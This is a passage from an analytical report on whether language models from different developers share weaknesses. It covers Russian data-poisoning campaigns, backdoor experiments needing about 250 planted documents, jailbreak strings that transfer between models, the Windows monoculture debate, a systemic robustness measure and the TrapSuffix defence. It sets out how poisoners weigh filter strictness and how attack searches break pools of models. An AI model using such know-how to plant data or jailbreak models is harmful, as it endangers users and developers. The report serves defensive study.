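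More recent figures range from about 7 per cent to 70 per cent. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that mainstream media hardly cover, and about 70 per cent of each model's 128 answers repeated contested or false claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports a study by the think tank Demos in which about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the claims of a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, while 52 per cent rejected them outright. The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the Pravda network in only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

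These rates depend heavily on the questions. The highest comes from a test designed to find gaps in coverage, so it does not describe ordinary use. The Global Disinformation Index also blames live search, and Demos warns that chatbots find false material on credible-looking sites when they search.

The people running such campaigns may still hope to influence training. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* relays a Bloomberg report on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents include a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. But Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that the agency's approach was to reach chatbots indirectly by manipulating search engines.

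The evidence for the training route is stronger for ordinary state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies covering open training collections, pretraining experiments and tests of commercial models. Models answered more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though this comparison between countries shows only a correlation. The tests of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated part of the work and found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates.

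Such material is easy to find in the data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes 118 million state-media articles extracted from FineWeb and its multilingual sister collection, both already filtered. Governments publish these articles mainly for human readers, so the articles can influence models without anyone intending it.

The experiment by Souly and colleagues used a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else in the data and therefore had no competition. Centrum.cz cites it as proof that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model, but the result doesn't extend to claims that do have competition. A false story about the war in Ukraine, for example, competes with a great deal of accurate reporting. A planted claim has less competition during training, as in search, when its topic has little coverage.

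### Is shared data a surer guide than shared design?

Shared training data gives an attacker more certain knowledge than shared design does, but only about which pages are collected. Anyone can check whether Common Crawl has copied a given page, and it is much safer to assume that the next model will learn from the public web than that a closed model refuses requests in the same way as an open-weight one. The second assumption may well be wrong, as failed attacks on preference-trained models show.

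Attackers are limited mainly by not knowing how closed companies filter their training data. If a crawler collected 10,000 planted items, a filter like the one behind Dolma 3 would keep about 550, more than twice the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient to teach a model a simple behaviour. A filter that keeps 1 per cent would let in 100, which was too few in their experiments. Planting more items in case the filter is strict makes them easier to notice. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports that its developers removed the Pravda network's websites from their training data once investigators had identified them. The developers believe they were the first to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way.

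Secrecy about training data gives closed developers some protection. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects publish their data sources and filtering tools, which an attacker could study in advance, though nobody has measured how much that helps the attacker.

Adding licensed text to web data may do little to protect a model. Outsiders usually can't add to a private archive that a company has bought, but if the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data, the extra clean text barely dilutes their effect. When Souly and colleagues halved or doubled the clean data for their two smaller model sizes, the attack worked about equally well. Licensed text would help more if it replaced web text, or if the developer trained on it last, because further clean training gradually weakened the language-switching behaviour. Private data can also be compromised,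 because developers often hire outside contractors to write fine-tuning examples and an attacker might infiltrate those contractors.

A poisoner also has to wait for feedback until a company releases the model, and by then can no longer change what the model learned. Someone with a surrogate can instead revise an attack many times before trying it on the target.

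## Would more diversity among developers make models safer?

If models from different companies share weaknesses, an obvious remedy would be for developers to build models that differ more. Security specialists argued about a similar remedy two decades ago, when nearly everyone used Microsoft Windows.

### The argument over Windows

A farmer who plants a single variety of crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the same point about software in *CyberInsecurity*, calling the dominance of Microsoft's products a security risk. According to EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, they wanted governments to accept that competition policy and security policy had become entangled. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) added that farmers can sustain a monoculture only with ever more energy and fertiliser.

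The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why widely used products suffer more from viruses and worms. Attackers prefer popular targets, and a worm can usually jump to another machine if most machines run the same software. Jailbreaks don't spread between models by themselves, but people share them, and instructions planted on a web page reach every agent that reads the page.

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan generalised the idea to cases without an attacker. According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), society can end up worse off when decision-makers all adopt the same scoring rule than when they make noisier, independent judgements, even if the shared rule looks best to each of them. Someone wrongly rejected by one bank's model can apply to another bank, but this is little help if every bank uses the same model.

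Bruce Schneier, who had helped write the 2003 report, later found three flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) observes that computers running the same software still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and updates, so the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also objects that diversity takes money and expertise, and that one system locked down by experts is far safer than two run by people who know them less well. Finally, he argues that two or three varieties add little. South American potatoes survive disease because there are hundreds of varieties, but a network that mixes two systems is open to attacks on either. Bradner (2004) had similarly argued that an attack might reach only a tenth of an organisation's machines if it used ten unrelated operating systems, but that hardly anyone could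 find more than three. He therefore called the warnings accurate but irrelevant.

The strongest case for uniformity came from a workshop held for the US Air Force, which planned to put virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, wrote the workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). They divided attacks into three kinds:

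- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a system. Uniformity helps here, because experts can perfect one configuration, while in a varied network some machine is almost certain to be set up badly.
- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse.
- Trust attacks exploit what one system assumes about another. Variety can make these worse, because one compromised machine may open the way to the rest.

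They advised the Air Force to adopt the uniform software and then use automated tools to make each copy slightly different. Windows Vista already did this by randomising where parts of the operating system sit in memory, so an attack that depends on an exact location usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider (2009) defended the same combination in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*. They warned that the protection is only probabilistic, and that people who study security in the open lack good figures on which kind of attack is most common.

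The three kinds have rough counterparts in language models. A service's configuration consists of its filters, hidden instructions and tool permissions. Jailbreaks exploit flaws in the model itself, and planted instructions exploit an agent's trust in what it reads. If the analogy holds, companies should copy each other's best filters and settings but use different models.

### Ten models and one attack

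Suppose a given attack succeeds against each of ten models with probability 0.3. The outcomes may be independent, or they may be identical, so that the attack succeeds against all ten models or none.

| | Independent failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of models that one attack breaks | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that at least one model falls | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| Chance that all ten fall | 0.000006 | 0.3 |
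| Average number of attacks until one model has fallen | 1.03 | 3.3 |
| Average number of attacks until every model has fallen | 8.7 | 3.3 |

The last two rows assume that each new attack has a fresh chance of 0.3, whatever happened to the earlier ones.

Whether diversity helps depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs just one model to explain how to build a weapon is almost certain to succeed against ten models that fail independently, so the risk depends on the weakest model. Someone who hides instructions on a web page gains a little from each agent that obeys them, so the average gain is the same whether the agents fail independently or together. An attacker who needs every model to fail at once, such as one who must get past several models that check each other's work, is very unlikely to succeed if the models fail independently.

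Diversity also matters if one large disaster is worse than several small ones. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of broken models. Independent failures then cause 11.1 units of damage on average, and identical failures cause 30.

These figures use a rate of 0.3 in both cases, but common defences are meant to lower that rate. If a shared, well-tested defence cut it to 0.2, an attack would break two models on average instead of three. Spreading out the failures can't lower that average. If damage grows with the square of the number of models broken, the shared defence would have to cut the rate to about 0.11 before an attack on ten identical models did as little damage as one on ten independent models at 0.3. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard would also work by lowering the rate.

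Real models lie somewhere between the two cases, because their failures overlap but do not coincide.

### Counting the attacks it takes to break a pool

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a way to measure where a group of models lies between these extremes. The success rate against each model doesn't reveal how far their weaknesses overlap, and the transfer rate of a single attack leaves out attackers who try several. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models. For a pool of $M$ models and a target share of $1-\delta$,

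$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min_{V}\left\{\,|V| \;:\; \text{the attacks in } V \text{ together break at least } (1-\delta)M \text{ models}\right\}$$

Suppose one attack breaks five of eight models, another breaks two more, and a third breaks the last. If no smaller set of attacks breaks all eight, the measure for the whole pool is 3/8. Breaking half the pool takes one attack, so the measure for that target is 1/8. A low value means the models' weaknesses overlap. If no set of attacks reaches the target share, the paper sets the value to 1.

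Finding the smallest set of attacks that breaks every model would take too much computing. The researchers instead search for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, remove those models, and repeat the search on the rest. The resulting count can be too high but never too low. For a pool of eight models, it could be up to about three times the true number even if every search found the best possible attack ($1 + \ln 8 \approx 3.1$). A weak search makes a pool look more diverse than it is, much as weak attacks made some defences look strong.

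They first tried the measure on three pools of 20 networks that read handwritten digits. The networks in the least varied pool shared their design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. The middle pool also varied the data and some training settings, and the most varied pool added different architectures. Breaking the most varied pool took substantially more attacks than breaking either of the others, especially when the attacker could change each pixel only slightly. They then had one teacher network label 240,000 images and trained the 20 networks in the most varied pool on its labels. The number of attacks needed to break 85 per cent of them fell substantially, although each individual network was about as hard to fool as before.

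The experiments with language models followed the same plan. The researchers fine-tuned each pool on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and then on answers attributed to Claude Opus. At each stage they searched for strings that made the models comply with 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average number of strings per request.

| Pool | Target | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
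|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five companies | Break all | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models from five companies | Break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | Break all | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | Break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Neither pool was a monoculture at the start, and the larger one still wasn't at the end, when breaking eight models took nearly four different strings. One string was usually enough to break half of the Qwen and Llama pool, even before distillation. Of the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 accounted for most of the drop in the larger pool and Claude Opus for most of the drop in the smaller one.

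The number of attacks fell after training on a common teacher, but the results don't show that the common teacher was the reason. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe no control pool whose models had the same amount of fine-tuning with different teachers, or on answers that people wrote. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals whatever the teacher. A model that no longer refuses will be broken by whatever string the attacker made for the others, so the number of attacks drops even though the models have acquired no common weakness. Some of the parent models were base models without safety training, and training on any teacher's answers may make such models more helpful, including with harmful requests.

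In a separate pool of ten small models, the researchers found that systemic robustness fell by 15.0 per cent while individual robustness fell by only 5.3 per cent, and they treat the faster fall as a sign of shared vulnerability. But systemic robustness can also fall faster when models fail independently. If ten independent models each become 5.3 per cent less likely to resist an attack, going from 0.70 to 0.663, the average number of attacks needed to break them all drops from about 8.7 to 7.6, or about 12 per cent. The size of this drop depends on the starting rate. The digit networks are better evidence of shared vulnerability because their individual robustness held steady while the number of attacks needed fell.

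The paper is also inconsistent about which Claude model supplied the data. The abstract and main results name Opus 4.6, while the introduction and the descriptions of the pools name Opus 4.5. The paper may be describing two sets of data, or one of the names may be a mistake. Some of the fine-tuned models came from the community, and their data are only "attributed to" Claude. In one further test, on the models linked to Opus 4.5, the researchers chose the worst cases separately for the parents (25 requests) and their descendants (22 requests), so the two results are not directly comparable.

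### Separate teams, shared mistakes

More developers would not necessarily mean more varied models. Ghanem points out that IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, treats an organisation as independent of the developer if it is technically, managerially and financially separate. Two organisations could meet all three conditions and still license the same model or fine-tune the same base model.

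Software engineers tried to create variety deliberately through "N-version programming", in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. It works best if the programs fail independently, but those in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment did not. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated that experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI agents from several companies instead of student programmers. They gave the agents the original specification, for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. The researchers then ran all 48 programs on a million random inputs.

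There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. In more than half of the pairs of failing programs from different agents (87 of 158), both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faults came from one geometrical mistake. The specification asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, and many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Some of the rarer faults came from ambiguity in the specification, which would mislead any team.

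Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, across all 17,296 possible groups. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents, but much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program that accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, almost the highest number that any two programs failed on together.

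About one random input in 2,400 hits one of those 419 cases, but an attacker who knows about the circle mistake can choose such an input every time. Voting therefore protects much better against accidents than against someone who looks for faults most of the programs share. The experiment used a single specification, and the agents' programs might fail more independently on other tasks.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) is a broader study, covering 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Programs from different models varied more than programs from the same model. But programs from different models still failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so using different models helped only partially.

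A checker that works differently from a language model may do better than a second model. Ghanem cites a result by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller that methods chosen to be different can, in principle, do better than methods that fail independently, because one tends to succeed where the other fails. He notes that rule-based programs and mathematical proofs that code is correct don't share a language model's blind spots for the faults they cover. For example, a rule that stops an agent from sending files to unapproved addresses works even if someone has misled the agent. But such rules can't determine whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous, so models will still have to do part of the checking.

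### Making models differ on purpose

Researchers have tried to train ensembles, groups of image classifiers that decide together, so that an image that fools one member doesn't fool the rest. One method penalises networks whose gradients point in similar directions. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the defence, can search for an image that fools all the members at once. Schaeffer and colleagues broke eight vision-language models with a single image, but the image failed on models outside the group. This suggests that variety offers more protection when the attacker can't inspect every model involved.

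A cheaper method is to alter one model slightly. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRA to fine-tune a model so that a program searching for an attack string is drawn towards strings that look promising but don't work. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, strings optimised on the original models with a method designed to make attacks transfer never worked on the altered versions. For a company that builds a closed service on a public model, a small secret change may therefore be enough to stop strings developed on the public model from working.

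The published success rates need correcting, however. The abstract gives an average below 0.01 per cent, but the main table gives it as 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 1 per cent. That average also leaves out successful jailbreaks that contained one of the defenders' trap fragments, because the defenders could trace them. Du and colleagues list 124 successful jailbreaks, 109 of them traceable. Three models, five attack methods and 100 requests make 1,500 attempts, so about 8 per cent succeeded, still far below the 53 per cent on the undefended models.

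They also tested attackers who knew about the defence. On the altered Qwen, attackers had no successes on 25 requests, even when they knew every trap fragment or searched for much longer. An attack with a true success rate of 5 per cent would still fail on all 25 about 28 per cent of the time. The defence relies on making the search harder, and Yang and colleagues showed with SecAlign that a better search can greatly raise a near-zero success rate.

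TrapSuffix, which makes small changes to a model's weights, mostly protects the altered model and does little for others. The researchers optimised attack strings on three models before and after alteration, then tried them on three closed models. The average success rate fell from 15.0 to 10.7 per cent for strings optimised on Llama, stayed at 10.3 for Qwen, and rose from 2.0 to 3.7 for Vicuna. The defence does not cover jailbreaks written in ordinary language, because these need no search for strings. People who share jailbreaks online or plant instructions in documents often use ordinary language, so small changes to the weights may not stop the attacks that transfer most easily between models.

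Developers could also train on the same data and change only the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights. Cohen and colleagues study when this makes models fail separately. If a single model gets a certain input wrong with probability $q$, then $k$ models trained on independent datasets would all get it wrong with probability $q^k$. When the models share one dataset, that probability depends on where the error comes from.

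Some errors come from what the data leave out. One example in the paper is a rare group of qualified applicants who make up a share $p$ of the population. If nobody from the group appears in the shared data, every model may reject its members, and retraining with new random choices won't help. With $t/p$ examples, the chance that the group is missing is about

$$(1-p)^{t/p} \approx e^{-t}$$

With $t = 1$ this is 37 per cent, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes about seven times as much data. Cohen and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case.

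Other errors come from the random choices themselves, and then new choices do help. Let $\rho$ be an upper limit on how often a model's answer changes when it is trained on a new dataset with the same random choices. The chance that all $k$ models fail on an input is at most

$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k$$

for all but a fraction $\sqrt{\rho}$ of possible datasets. With $q = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$ the bound is $0.3^k$. For ten models that is about 0.000006, the same as for the ten independent models above. But the data needed for such stable training grow roughly with $1/\rho^2$, so it is usually cheaper to divide the data and train each model on its own part.

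These theorems cover yes-or-no classifiers with no attacker, and the researchers leave text generation to future work. They still suggest looking for variety in training examples. Wei and colleagues traced some jailbreaks to forms of text that safety training never covered. If every company's refusal examples leave out the same forms, training more models on similar examples will reproduce the gap. To close it, at least one company would need examples that the others lack. The digit network results are consistent with this, since the pool that varied only in its starting weights was easy to break with few attacks.

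### Who would pay

If developers each trained on a different part of the web, their models' mistakes would be more independent, but each developer would have less data and would probably build a weaker model. The benefit would go mostly to people who use several models, or who depend on services that do. Companies that compete on ability therefore have little reason to give up data for a safer market. Kleinberg and Raghavan described this problem, in which every company's best choice leaves everyone with the same blind spots. Geer and colleagues recommended government intervention in the case of Windows. A regulator could do something similar here, for instance by funding models built from different data or steering public contracts towards them.

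Customers already have a reason to pay for diverse models where a mistake would be expensive. A bank can run three models from different companies and act only when they agree. This roughly triples the running cost, but the bank itself gets the protection. The method works best for decisions with a few possible answers, because it is hard to tell whether three essays agree. It also works only to the extent that the models differ, which the bank can't judge from the companies' names.

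Developers can justify changes that protect their own models. One such change, TrapSuffix, adds only about 16 megabytes per model, but it lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by 1.5 percentage points and Vicuna's by 4.2. A company also benefits directly from keeping its refusal examples secret and unlike everyone else's, because attacks practised on open-weight models should then transfer less well. But outside experts can't test a defence they know nothing about, and the argument for common defences depends on many people testing them.

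A regulator that wanted to require diversity would also need a way to measure it. Birman and Schneider's report on the Air Force workshop concluded in 2008 that nobody had one. Systemic adversarial robustness is an early candidate. One of the searches that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use needs only the models' written answers, so an outside tester with permission to attack closed models could estimate this robustness without their weights. The tester would need to use a strong search and run the models without their filters, so that differences between the filters weren't mistaken for differences between the models.
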